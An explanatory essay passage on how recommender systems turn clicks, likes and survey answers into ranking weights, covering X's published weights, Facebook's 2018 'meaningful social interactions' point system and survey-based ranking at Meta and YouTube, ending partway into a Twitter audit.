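# Who Decides Which Human Priorities Count When an Algorithm Optimises for Behaviour Data

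## How behaviour data come to stand for what people want

A recommender system is a program that chooses which few items from a large stock a particular user will see. Facebook's news feed, YouTube's home page, TikTok, Netflix and Spotify all depend on one, because the stock is too big for anyone to look through. The company has no direct way of knowing what a given user cares about, but it has records of what they clicked, how long they watched, which posts they liked, answered or passed on, and whether they came back the next day. These records are behaviour data. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Raghavan, 2022) describes how platforms look at what users do to find out what they want. Chatbot makers use people's ratings of answers in much the same way.

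Behaviour data are a proxy, meaning something measurable that stands in for something that matters but is hard to measure. Before a program can use a like, a twelve-second pause and an angry reply to rank posts, someone must decide which of them count, how much each counts and whose acts weigh most. Usually the company's staff decide, though occasionally researchers, courts, legislators, users or voters have done so. Whoever decides also settles which human priorities the service will serve. People who try to correct the click data risk paternalism, which means steering or overriding someone's choice for that person's own good, based on a theory about what they "really" care about.

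### From a stock of posts to a ranked feed

Companies keep the details of their recommenders secret, but the general design is known. Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022) pieced it together in *How Platform Recommenders Work* from company blogs, employees' papers, journalism and leaked documents, and found the same steps across services.

1. Automated filters take out items that the law or the service's own rules forbid, or flag them for a penalty later on. This typically happens once, for all users alike.
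2. The program cuts what remains, possibly millions of items, to about 500 candidates for one user. Where people follow accounts, the candidates may be mostly new posts from those accounts. Elsewhere a small, fast model makes a rough guess at what the user might respond to.
3. A larger model predicts, for every candidate, the probability that this user will like it, comment on it, share it and so on. Its makers train it on past behaviour data, and they train it for accuracy alone.
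4. The ranking algorithm multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the products and sorts the candidates by their totals.
5. A last pass reorders the top of the list, for instance so that a single author or a single news story does not fill the screen.

These acts are collectively called engagement, and a service that sorts posts by their weighted total is "optimising for engagement". This involves both predicting the acts and deciding how much each one counts. Anyone with access to the data can check a prediction by showing the post and seeing whether the user comments, but there is no comparable test for whether a comment should count as much as three likes.

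Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, reprints the simplified formula that Thorburn and colleagues use to show how the weighing works:

Value = 1 × Pr(like) + 3 × Pr(comment) + 10 × Pr(share) + 4 × (expected dwell time) − 6 × Pr(fake account) − 7 × Pr(low-quality news) − 10 × Pr(clickbait)

"Pr" is short for probability, and dwell time is how long the user looks at the item. The last three terms are penalties, which depend on estimates of what sort of item this is, not on how the user will react. The formula is only a sketch. It doesn't specify a unit for dwell time, and if the unit were seconds, a ten-second look would add 40 points and outweigh everything else. But Facebook, Instagram's Explore page, YouTube and TikTok all rank with sums of this general form.

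An invented example shows how much the weights affect ranking. Two posts are competing for the top of one user's feed, leaving aside dwell time and the penalties. Post A is a pleasant photograph that the user may well like but will probably not reply to. Post B is a provocation that few people like but many reply to.

| | Pr(like) | Pr(comment) | Pr(share) | Score at weights 1, 3, 10 | Score at weights 1, 1, 3 |
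|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Post B | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.71 | 0.26 |

At the original weights, Post A scores 0.30 + 0.06 + 0.10 = 0.46 and Post B scores 0.05 + 0.36 + 0.30 = 0.71, so the provocation ranks first. Cutting the comment weight to 1 and the share weight to 3 puts the photograph first, by 0.35 to 0.26. The predictions are the same in both cases; the order changed because someone revised the weights. Penalties can also reverse the order. At the original weights, an estimated 3 per cent chance that Post B is clickbait lowers its score by 0.30, enough to put it below Post A.

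Thorburn and colleagues list several ways of setting the weights. Staff may favour one kind of behaviour, as YouTube does with watch time. They may also adjust the weights whenever the interface changes, since a bigger like button draws more likes and makes each like less informative. Some services fit the weights to the individual user. Others let an algorithm search for the weights that most improve a single overriding measure, such as how many users stay with the service. This method still depends on human judgement, because someone has to choose the measure.

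In August 2026 X, formerly Twitter, published the working weights of its "For You" feed. Antipov (2026) lists them in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times as much as a like"): 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the link, −43.2 for pressing "not interested" and −234 for reporting the post. X's developers explained in a note the next day that each weight is multiplied by the predicted probability that this particular viewer will take that action, and that a report is on average over a thousand times less likely than a like. They were correcting readers who had divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. Suppose the model gives a like a probability of 0.02 and a report 0.00002. The like then adds 0.01 to the score and the report subtracts a little under 0.005, about half as much.

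X's weights therefore express how much the company values an act and also compensate for how rare the act is, and a reader of the list cannot separate the two without knowing how often each act typically occurs. Other settings are easier to interpret. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the same code, describes a bonus that raises the reply weight from 5 to 20 when the viewer and the author of an original post follow each other. X has plainly decided to give more room to conversation between acquaintances. The weights also change over time. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, by Mick, an X user who goes through each release with the help of an AI model, reports that by December the weight for "not interested" had moved to −55.72 and the weight for a like to 0.708. The "not interested" penalty was numerically larger than in August, but it had shrunk from about 86 times the weight of a like to about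 79 times.

### What a choice reveals

People inferred wants from behaviour long before feeds existed. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed basing the theory of demand on what became known as revealed preference. If a shopper buys tea when they could have afforded coffee, the purchase reveals that they prefer tea to coffee, and a consistent shopper will not later buy coffee while they can still afford tea. The approach appealed to Samuelson because it required no claims about what goes on in people's heads. People now use the term more loosely for any want inferred from a choice.

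Inferring what people want from what they choose is less reliable in a feed than in a shop. A shopper choosing between two packets has seen both, but someone scrolling sees only the posts that earlier steps let through. A click shows, at most, that they preferred that post to the ones around it and to putting the phone down. It gives no evidence about how they would have responded to the posts that were filtered out.

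Amartya Sen raised a more basic objection in two papers, from 1973 and 1977. He argued that observed choices alone cannot reveal a person's preferences, even in a shop. Brown gives the example of a smoker lighting up. An onlooker cannot tell whether the smoker is enjoying a well-earned reward or feeling ashamed of having bought another pack. Sen held that we need other sources to find out, "including introspection and discussion". He also described what he called commitment, where people knowingly choose what is worse for themselves because they think it right. An observer who took every choice as a guide to the chooser's own benefit would badly misjudge such people.

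Brown then applies this to a user who skips one video and stays on the next for twelve seconds. The user may enjoy videos like that one. They may also have found it eye-catching but consider the whole genre a waste of time, or have watched it in order to hate it, or not have been watching at all because their spouse had started talking. The log contains the same twelve seconds in each case. The example is slightly unfair to real systems, which collect thousands of such moments and can average out chance interruptions. But averaging doesn't help a user who repeatedly watches videos they regret, because the more regularly they do it, the more confident the prediction that they will watch another becomes.

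Another way to learn what people want is to ask them. A stated preference is what a person says they want, for instance in a survey. It can be about a single item or something as broad as the kind of news they want to follow. The line between stated preferences and behaviour data is blurry, because pressing "not interested" or giving a rating is logged as behaviour but is also very nearly a statement.

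People can also want things they would rather not want. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, which are desires for things, from second-order desires, which are desires about one's desires. An addict, for example, may want the drug and also want not to want it. Brown quotes the philosophers Schuster and Lazar on a milder case, a reader who clicks on every headline about a faded celebrity but would prefer not to be the kind of person who does. Brown concludes that recommenders frustrate second-order desires by design, because such desires cannot be inferred from the behaviour that drives the ranking.

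Some evidence suggests that the conflict is common. Brown cites an experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, who let people set limits on their own phone use that they could not easily override. Without being paid to do so, 78 per cent set limits that constrained them and kept them into the last weeks. So most participants wanted to restrain themselves, which a log of their scrolling could hardly have shown. Screen time fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over twelve weeks, which left about five-sixths of their use in place. The experiment offers little reason to think that people wished they were doing something else during most of that remaining time, although a limit on minutes doesn't measure what they thought of particular posts.

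Thorburn, Bengani and Stray took up the same problem in a later essay. *What Does it Mean to Give Someone What They Want?* (2022), a notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, summarises the essay as arguing that watching people's choices cannot tell us what they want or what is best for them. Taken literally, that claim is too strong, since someone who has scrolled past every cricket video for a year probably doesn't want cricket. Choices are evidence of what people want, but trouble starts when a company treats them as the only evidence.

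### From act to preference to welfare

*Like It or Not* (Khosrowi and Beck, 2026) examines how the research literature on recommenders explains why it is good for people to get what their clicks predict. On the standard account, the system estimates users' preferences and uses the estimates to recommend items that are good for them. The recommendations are good because they satisfy preferences, and a person's welfare consists in having their preferences satisfied. Khosrowi and Beck call this justification "severely undertheorized and defective". They argue that the field has no coherent account of how choice, preference and welfare are related, and so no explicit theory of which preferences matter for welfare. Instead, they argue, researchers vaguely invoke old economic theories that behavioural science and philosophy have since undermined.

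A recommendation benefits a user in the way the standard account describes only if three links hold, and each can fail independently.

Behaviour can show what people want only if they chose it, and dwell time is weak evidence of choice. As Brown points out, when a flashy video catches someone's eye for a few seconds, they have not really decided to watch it, and someone who stops scrolling to listen to their spouse has made no decision about what is on the screen.

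Even when recorded behaviour reflects a choice, it shows what a person wants only if the choice reflects a preference they would stand by. Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, review behavioural research on why it may not. People give in to temptation, stick to habits when something better is available, and take the first acceptable option when they are tired or overloaded. A program that ranks by such choices reproduces these biases and may strengthen them, since what it shows people affects what they choose later. It may also change the preferences themselves. *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021) argues that training for long-run results gives a system an incentive to do so.

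The preference, even a sincere one, must also be for something that is good for the person. Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) describe a difficult case in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*. Suppose a user has said that they want dieting videos, but the service can infer that they have an eating disorder, and research shows that such videos harm people with eating disorders. Relying on stated preferences instead of behaviour data doesn't help here, because the user has said they want something harmful. Stray and colleagues leave open whether the service may refuse to show the videos, and whether it must.

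*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) rejects approaches to AI that treat human preferences as basic, whether in describing how people decide or in saying what is good for them. Khosrowi and Beck make the narrower argument that researchers who justify their field by appeal to preferences should be able to say which preferences they mean. Their argument doesn't show that feeds leave people worse off, since plenty of things work before anyone has a theory of them. But while the relevant preferences remain unspecified, there is no agreed meaning of "better" by which to judge a company's claim that its new ranking is better for users.

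### Why companies count clicks all the same

Stray and colleagues ask what feeds should optimise for if not engagement, a question any critic of behaviour data has to face. Feeds need some ranking because readers cannot search for news they have not heard of, and the pool of material has kept growing since the first recommenders of the 1990s.

Behaviour data have several advantages as a basis for that ranking. They cost almost nothing, because the service records them anyway. They cover every user, including the great majority who would never fill in a questionnaire, and they reflect changes in users' interests. They also avoid the considerable errors of self-report. People forget what they watched and adjust their answers to sound respectable. They are also unreliable judges of the feed in front of them. Stray and colleagues mention research suggesting that controls with no effect can raise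 users' satisfaction, and other work in which users failed to notice large effects of controls that worked.

The argument from respect deserves at least as much weight. A service that goes by what people do defers to them, in a sense. It doesn't tell the fan of silly videos that they ought to prefer documentaries. A designer who decides that certain clicks don't express what the user truly wants needs some other basis for saying what does, and that can easily be the designer's own taste. Frankfurt's distinction doesn't prevent this unless someone asks users about their second-order desires, since an outsider who guesses at them has even less evidence than one who counts clicks.

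Personalisation seems to benefit people, at least where researchers have tried to measure it. Uğurel and Yabe report a large field experiment by Donnelly and others that compared personalised rankings with a single bestseller ranking for everyone. Personalisation produced substantial but uneven gains in consumer surplus, the difference between what things are worth to buyers and what they pay. Economists usually estimate consumer surplus from people's choices, so the result assumes that choices track welfare, which is the point in dispute. That assumption is probably tolerable for shopping, but much weaker for someone scrolling in bed at one in the morning.

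Schleef (2026), in *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms*, avoids some of these problems by measuring subjects' preferences before giving them choices to make with an algorithm's help. Subjects ended up with options of higher expected value when the algorithm optimised only for their utility. In an earlier draft, Schleef also reports that they would pay for better recommendations but underestimated how much they would gain, which suggests that they would look for a better algorithm less often than they should. Much also depends on the aim the system's owner sets. In simulations of a film recommender, *Welfare Properties of Recommender Systems* found that a version built to maximise profit left consumers with 8 per cent less surplus than a version built to serve them. None of these studies is about a social feed, where nobody pays by the item and the best outcome for the user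 may be to close the app.

### Four questions to ask of any such system

Whether one follows the formula, the critics or the defenders, somebody still has to decide which priorities count. One can find out who decides by asking who chose the measure, whose actions or words supplied its data, who could contest it, and whose priorities it left out.

The choice of measure is often the easiest to trace, because someone set the weights, even if their name is not public. It is harder to establish whose behaviour went into the data. Brown, following the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, describes the typical prediction as based on how similar users engaged with similar posts. Much of what a person sees therefore depends on what other people did, and people who constantly comment and share leave far more data than those who only read.

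People need to know what a measure is before they can contest it. X's release of its code goes further than most in allowing this. Keith Coleman, the company's vice-president of product, said its engineers would consider changes to the code from members of the public, according to a TechCrunch report reproduced in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. Commenters on Slashdot objected that outsiders cannot check whether the published code is the code that runs. Members of the public would also be able to suggest a weight but not vote on it.

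Missed priorities are the hardest to see, because a want that leaves no trace in the data does not look like a failure to anyone reading it. Haupt (2025), in *Preference Measurement Error, Concentration in Recommendation Systems, and Persuasion*, shows that some groups' priorities can be missed more than others'. In Haupt's model, a recommender has only noisy information about who belongs to a majority and who to a minority. If the errors are equally likely in both directions, recommendations become more concentrated and welfare more unequal than they would be with full information. An invented example shows why. Suppose that 80 users in 100 want sport and 20 want opera, and that behaviour data indicate the right taste three times out of four. The data will indicate opera for 35 users, of whom 15 want opera and 20 want sport. Because sport is the more common preference even in this group,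 a program that maximises correct recommendations will show sport to everyone. It will be right about 80 users, compared with 75 if it had followed the data, but wrong about all 20 who wanted opera.

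## Facebook's point system for "meaningful" interactions

Companies seldom disclose their internal arguments about how to weight user behaviour. Facebook's are public because Frances Haugen, a former product manager, gave a large set of internal documents to the US Securities and Exchange Commission and to Congress in 2021. Many of these "Facebook Papers" concern a 2018 change in which the company, now Meta, set out to rank posts in the news feed by how much meaningful contact they produced. To do this, it had to decide how much a like should count as meaningful contact.

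### Two reasons for one change

During 2017, Facebook's users commented, liked and reshared less than before. Posts about people's own lives had been declining for years, despite the company's attempts to stop it. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal investigation by Hagey and Horwitz, reports that staff feared people would eventually leave altogether. Staff never worked out what caused the decline, but they suspected that the spread of professionally made video had contributed.

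Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, announced in January 2018 that the feed would favour posts that got people interacting, and gave users' well-being as the reason. Research suggested that passively watching things was worse for people than interacting with friends and family. Zuckerberg expected the change to reduce the time people spent on Facebook, and presented this as a sacrifice. In an internal training video, an employee spoke of an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies, but also gave a business reason: "People will probably leave the app if it's bad for them."

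The two reasons are compatible, and the employee may well have believed both, but they call for different evidence. Finding out whether people are better off requires asking them, while a count of comments can show whether conversation has revived. Facebook adopted a count as its measure and called it "meaningful social interactions" (MSI).

### Putting a number on meaning

Facebook's team had little more than a month to settle the weights. According to *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, Metz's CNN report on the documents, the team surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. It also used earlier experiments, which had given some posts a few extra likes and others a few extra comments, to predict how many more posts people would write themselves. The scale therefore combined what people said mattered to them with what got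 them to post more, which mattered to Facebook.

| Act | Points, first half of 2018 |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare with no added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Hagey and Horwitz report the same figures except for events, where they list 5 points for replying to an invitation and 30 for an RSVP. A comment was "significant" if it contained at least five different words or word-like units. A message or reshare could also qualify by including a photo or video.

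Facebook could then adjust the points for how close the two people were, multiplying them by 0.5 if they only belonged to the same group and by 0.3 if they were strangers. Assuming friends' acts counted in full, a five-word comment earned 30 points from a friend and 9 from a stranger. If ten strangers each left a five-word insult under a post, it would earn 90 points, the same as if 90 friends had liked it.

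Each score reflects an assumption about what people value. A like earned one point, as little more than an acknowledgement. A reaction earned five, on the assumption that stronger feeling means a better post, whatever the feeling is. A plain reshare also earned five, although many people in the survey placed little value on having their posts reshared, which they saw as something between the sharer and the sharer's friends. A comment earned thirty, on the assumption that effort is a sign of meaning. The five-word rule counted "You are a complete idiot" as a significant comment but not "Thinking of you".

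The multipliers for closeness had the best support, since people in the survey found more meaning in whom they interacted with than in the type of interaction. Yet the reported points depend more on the type. An interaction with a friend earns a little over three times as many points as the same interaction with a stranger, while a five-word comment earns thirty times as many as a like. Part of that gap may only compensate for the rarity of comments, as some of X's weights do. Even so, the survey gave reason to expect that the relationship would count for more.

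Being friends on Facebook also doesn't reliably show that two people are close. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* (Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin) quotes an employee who argued in May 2018 that ranking itself had devalued friendship. If the feed hides posts from people who don't interest you, you lose nothing by adding them, and "friend" comes to mean someone who might one day share something worth reading.

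Jenna Burrell, research director at the non-profit Data & Society, told Metz that the research looked limited because the document doesn't mention asking people about the content of posts or comments. A Facebook spokeswoman replied that much internal and external research had gone into MSI, and that the company had run three tests on a subset of users before launch. Both may be right, because the tests could show how the new weights changed behaviour, but a scale that didn't account for the words in a comment could not distinguish a reconciliation from an argument.

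### What the change did

The change worked, judged by what it counted. Tests in August 2018 showed that it had slowed the fall in comments and mostly raised the number of people who used Facebook each day. It did less well in some countries. By April 2018 it was reducing the number of daily Android users in India, and by the end of September Facebook had identified 11 countries where it mixed MSI with more video. Early in 2019 the ranking team concluded that MSI was no longer an effective way to increase visits.

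The evidence on well-being is much weaker. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), a review by academics and platform staff, lists several of Facebook's own tests. In 2018 the company surveyed 100,000 people to compare users who had the new ranking with a group that had gone without it for six months, and found no difference in general well-being. In another test that year, the new ranking raised the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5 per cent. Ranking changes rarely shift such broad measures enough for an experiment to detect, so a small benefit remains possible. But many users told Facebook's data scientists that summer that their feeds had got worse, even though the change was meant to benefit them.

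Publishers had learned which posts spread on Facebook. In the autumn of 2018 Jonah Peretti, head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed Facebook about a post titled "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying". It had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed for publishing it, while news videos and articles about animals had trouble reaching people. Peretti wrote that his staff felt pressure to make bad content. He had an interest in complaining, because BuzzFeed had lost 13 per cent of its traffic in the first half of the year. But in November a Facebook researcher found that posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks when their comments were more negative, and that other popular publishers had the same problem.

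Political parties reported a similar effect. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had moved its posts from half negative to 80 per cent negative, and Facebook's researchers heard related complaints from Spain, Taiwan and India. Politicians have good reason to blame someone else for their own attacks, and Andy Stone, a Facebook spokesman, pointed out that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the company existed. Still, a scale that gives thirty points for an angry sentence would encourage the behaviour the parties described.

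Facebook's data scientists found one fix in a part of the formula called "downstream MSI", which ranked a post higher if the program expected people further along a chain of reshares to comment on it or share it again. In the spring of 2020 Facebook stopped using it for posts about civic matters and health, after early tests showed that removing it reduced the spread of false content. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, proposed going further. By then the company was judging attempts to correct MSI by their effect on MSI itself. Stepanov told colleagues that Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

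### The price of an angry face

The documents give the clearest picture of the weight for reaction emoji, because they follow it for about three years. The Washington Post article *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reports that in 2017 Facebook made every reaction, including "angry", worth five likes. A staff member warned that favouring "controversial" posts could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait, and a colleague answered, "It's possible."

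In 2018 Facebook cut the weight of every emoji reaction to that of four likes. The next year its data scientists found that angry reactions were much more frequent on misinformation, toxic posts and low-quality news. Staff proposed lower weights for "angry" and some other reactions, but the company decided at the last minute not to adopt them worldwide. A staff member later said the company had chosen caution "by not trying to distinguish different reaction types". Giving anger and love the same weight still rewarded people for making others angry, even if it may have looked neutral.

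In 2020, after further research had found that people consistently disliked getting angry reactions to their own posts, Facebook cut the value of every reaction to 1.5 likes. In September it cut "angry" to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two likes. Its data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence. There had been three years of argument about what the company would have to give up, but the data scientists found no change in users' level of activity.

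Reason (2021), a libertarian magazine, objected that the coverage had left out "love" reactions, which had the same weight and which people used about 25 times as often. That ratio matches a 2020 document, which lists weekly totals of 63 billion likes, 11 billion "love" reactions and 429 million angry ones. At five points each, angry reactions supplied about 2 billion points a week and love reactions 55 billion, while likes, at one point each, supplied 63 billion. Anger's small share may help to explain why users' activity didn't fall when Facebook dropped it from the score. But the feed ranks individual posts, and angry reactions were concentrated on particular kinds of post, so they could still supply a large share of the points for a false story about vaccines, for example.

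There was also a case for giving angry reactions some weight. Staff pointed out that anger is a core human emotion, and that posts which make people angry may be essential to protest movements against corrupt governments. A weight of zero doesn't remove such posts, but it means that an angry reaction to a post about a corrupt mayor no longer helps the post reach other people. Facebook's staff decided this for users, partly with the press in mind. Metz quotes a July 2020 proposal whose writers had asked the communications team whether 0 or 0.5 would be "more externally defendable".

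Other weights had even less to do with what users wanted. Facebook tended to give very high weights to new features it hoped people would adopt. Live video could count for up to 600 times the usual amount until the company capped the multiplier at 60 after the riot at the US Capitol in January 2021.

### "It takes two to tango"

Some months before most of this became public, Nick Clegg, then Facebook's vice-president of global affairs, defended the feed in *You and the Algorithm* (2021), an essay that SmartCompany republished in full. He compares the feed to a dinner that a couple make together, where one partner picks up groceries on the way home and the other decides what to cook with them. Similarly, he argues, users choose their friends, pages and groups, and the ranking algorithm arranges what these provide. Clegg calls this "a dynamic partnership between people and algorithms".

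Much of the essay is fair. People do choose sensational material, and polarising posts also circulate on messaging apps that have no ranking. By Clegg's figures, the 2018 change reduced time spent on Facebook by 50 million hours a day and the company's market value by billions of dollars, which doesn't fit the idea that Facebook only wants to keep people scrolling. Advertisers also dislike appearing next to hateful posts.

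Clegg also concedes, however, that Facebook's decision-makers set the algorithm's parameters, which seriously weakens the idea of a partnership. Users supply the actions, and the company decides how many points each is worth. In September 2020, Facebook cut the value of the angry reaction to zero. This was close to an experiment, because users stayed as active as before but the contents of their feeds changed. If the company can change what users see while their behaviour stays the same, users are not equal partners in shaping their feeds.

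The shopper in Clegg's story also knows how a tomato will be used, whereas Facebook users may not know what their clicks do. Zuckerberg once told a user publicly that people could click "angry" to signal that they disliked something. At the time, doing so made Facebook show similar posts more often, so anyone who followed this advice to see less of something was shown more of it. Clegg admits that users, unlike the couple, cannot see how their input is used, and proposes better explanations and more controls, such as a list of favourite friends and pages.

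Tech Policy Press' *Nick Clegg and Silicon Valley's Myth of the Empowered User* objects to the assumption that everyone is a rational person making informed decisions. A more ordinary problem seems to be that few people use the controls they are given. In the review by Cunningham and colleagues, most platforms reported that fewer than 10 per cent of users adjust their feeds other than by following accounts. When Meta let people hide the number of likes on posts, 0.72 per cent did so, but when it hid the numbers by default and let people restore them, 35 per cent left them hidden. It is hard to believe that the default changed what so many people wanted, so for most users, whoever chooses the default makes the decision.

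### Asking people, and guessing what they would have answered

The company's other remedy was to ask users directly, which it had done on a modest scale for years. Zhang and Chen (2016), in *Using Qualitative Feedback to Show Relevant Stories*, describe a panel of over a thousand people who rated their feeds every day, and surveys in which tens of thousands more rated how much they had wanted to see stories, from one to five stars. In 2019 Facebook began asking, "Is this post worth your time?" It argued in *Incorporating More Feedback Into News Feed Ranking* (2021) that such surveys mostly reach people outside the moment of reacting to a post, when an attention-grabbing headline presumably influences them less.

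A survey reaches only a few users, but a feed needs a score for every post and every user. *Using Surveys to Make News Feed More Personal* (Sethuraman, Vallmitjana and Levin, 2019) explains how Facebook uses the answers of a few to make predictions for everyone else. Facebook asked some people to name their closest friends, and looked for what set these friendships apart, such as tags in the same photos or check-ins at the same places. It then used these patterns to guess the close friends of people it had never asked. The "worth your time" survey works the same way. A model learns which features go with a "yes" and predicts the answer for each user and post, and the prediction becomes another weighted term in the ranking formula. The program still relies on behaviour data, but uses them to predict survey answers.

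A random survey depends less on the most active users than engagement does, as Cunningham and colleagues note, but it only reaches people who are willing to answer. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company. Kuaishou attaches the question "Are you satisfied with this video?" to about 0.5 per cent of views, and viewers click on fewer than 2 per cent of these questionnaires, which makes less than one answer per 10,000 views. The question appears only after seven seconds or half the video, so people who swipe away at once are never asked.

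There are so few survey answers that the much larger volume of behaviour data could override what the ranking model learns from them. Kuaishou prevents this by giving the answers a small, separate set of adjustable parameters inside the model. To check that the answers are meaningful, Li and colleagues show that satisfied viewers also watched and interacted more than usual. This is somewhat reassuring, but it is an odd test, because the survey exists precisely because watching and interacting are unreliable signs of satisfaction, and its most useful answers would be the ones that disagree with the behaviour data.

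Meta's researchers correct for uneven survey response by giving more weight to answers from groups that seldom reply, defined by age, region, activity and other traits. The method assumes that a light user under 25 who ignores the survey would have answered like the light users under 25 who responded. If people who are fed up with the app are also less likely to answer its surveys, weighting by age won't make up for their missing answers.

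The predictions are weak as well. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop behind the 2024 review used surveys about single posts, and one reported that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's actual answers, which means they account for about 4 per cent of the variation in those answers. Over billions of posts, that can still improve a feed. When Facebook added predicted "worth your time" answers to its ranking of political posts in a 15-day test in 2020, views of misinformation fell by 12 per cent. But for a single person and a single post, a prediction this weak is not much better than a guess.

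### Who chooses the question

Survey answers depend a good deal on wording. Cunningham and colleagues report that people answer differently when asked whether a post makes them angry than when asked whether it would make people angry. On five-point scales, it is hard to get anyone to choose less than a four. More troublingly, they note that a company can try different wordings until an innocuous question justifies a controversial demotion. Former employees have claimed that Facebook chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. If so, staff had already decided which posts to demote and looked for users to agree with them. Demoting falsehoods may be right, but then the company should defend it as its own policy.

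A platform may instead be tempted to choose the survey question that best serves its business. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a study by Meta researchers, compared three questions about recommended videos in 18 countries, with about 59,000 to 76,000 answers to each. The questions were whether the video was worth the viewer's time, how far it matched their interests, and how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like it. The study then tested which answers helped to predict whether people came back the next day. Its model was right 78 per cent of the time without survey answers, 83 per cent with answers to the question about returning, and 78 per cent with answers to the "worth your time" question.

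Bakhshi and colleagues prefer the question about returning, which makes sense if the aim is to bring people back. But users' opinions of a video did not help predict whether they returned the next day, which may worry anyone who wants to know whether users think their time is well spent. The answers to the two questions do overlap, with a correlation of 0.63 for similar kinds of content. Still, a company that chooses questions for how well they predict return visits will tend to discard opinions that would give users a reason to leave.

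Meta tested a cautious rule on a live service. A video got a fixed bonus if the model put its chance of a favourable survey answer above 0.76. Below 0.38 it got a penalty that grew as the chance fell, so a video at 0.18 lost twice as much as one at 0.28. Videos in between kept their old scores. Over 14 days, "not interested" clicks fell by 2.6 per cent and reported content by 1.36 per cent, while visits per user rose by 0.03 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues had known of no clear public evidence that ranking by surveys helps to retain users. This test provides some, though the increase in visits was very small.

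Meta uses the question about interests for Facebook Reels, its short-video feed. *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey that appears in randomly chosen sessions and collects thousands of answers a day. A small model uses the main system's existing predictions to estimate how each user would answer about each video. When it predicts that a video matches a user's interests, the user agrees 63.2 per cent of the time, up from 48.3 per cent under the older rules of thumb. Videos with a high estimate get a "modest boost" and those with a low one move down. In a test on more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4 per cent and low ones fell by 6.84 per cent. Total engagement also rose, by 5.2 per cent, so in this test Meta didn't have to give up engagement to improve survey ratings.

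YouTube has gone furthest in making survey answers part of its official aim. In 2021 it described "valued watchtime", which counts only the time people spend on videos they rate four or five stars out of five. A model predicts the ratings of everyone who doesn't answer, and staff hold back some real answers to check it. If people rarely give less than a four, the measure excludes little of their watch time. YouTube's current guidance for creators gives the algorithm two goals, helping viewers find videos they want to watch and maximising their long-term satisfaction. Todd Beaupré of YouTube, quoted by Search Engine Journal in 2025, said the company wanted to learn how viewers "feel about the time they're spending".

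YouTube sometimes overrides what viewers say they like, as well as what they click on. In 2021 it acknowledged that someone may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat, but said it still doesn't want to recommend that video. Human evaluators, and medical doctors for some subjects, judge whether such videos are misleading or harmful, and a model extends their judgements to other videos. This is only partly paternalism, since YouTube also cites its responsibility to society, but viewers have no say in what counts as misleading or harmful.

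Some survey questions are worded in a way that already passes judgment. Digital Watch's *YouTube enlists users to rate videos as AI slop* (2026) reports that in March 2026 YouTube began asking viewers whether a video feels like "AI slop", on a scale from "not at all" to "extremely". Viewers who enjoy machine-made videos can't say so on that scale.

### How Facebook weighs posts now

Facebook has replaced its 2018 point values with a scoring system that is harder to interpret. According to Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, an explanation for users updated in June 2026, the predictions behind a post's score include whether the user will scroll past, open it in full screen, follow a link out of Facebook or click "show more".

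A longer account on Meta's transparency site mentions over 100 prediction models and groups the main ones by how well they indicate that a post is valuable. The top group includes clicking, sharing, watching and "meaningfully" interacting, which now covers time spent viewing as well as comments and reactions. The chance that someone will find a post worth their time is in the second group. Each prediction's influence also varies from person to person, so reading time may count for more with someone who never presses "like". This improves on a single scale for two billion people, at least for those whose habits the old scale misrepresented. But Meta publishes no weights with either account, so Facebook's users cannot find out how many clicks outweigh their own opinion that a post was a waste of time. Nor can they dispute the weights as users of X can, for example over whether a reply deserves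 ten times as much as a like.

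## Twitter's ranking compared with what its users said they wanted

Facebook surveyed its own users and decided which results to publish, but outsiders have compared Twitter's ranking with its users' opinions. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports an audit from February 2023, five months before the service became X. The researchers collected the posts Twitter had picked for 806 users and the posts those users would have seen without any ranking, then asked the users which they wanted.

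Twitter's ranking algorithm worked much like Facebook's. In April 2023 it predicted ten kinds of engagement, including reposting, replying and staying on a post for at least two minutes.

### Two feeds and one questionnaire

The researchers recruited people through CloudResearch Connect, a site where people do online tasks for pay. Participants had to be adults in the United States who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. They installed a browser extension that copied the first ten posts of their recommended feed while an overlay hid them from view. At the same time, the researchers requested from Twitter the ten newest posts by accounts the person followed. The researchers left out advertisements and private posts.

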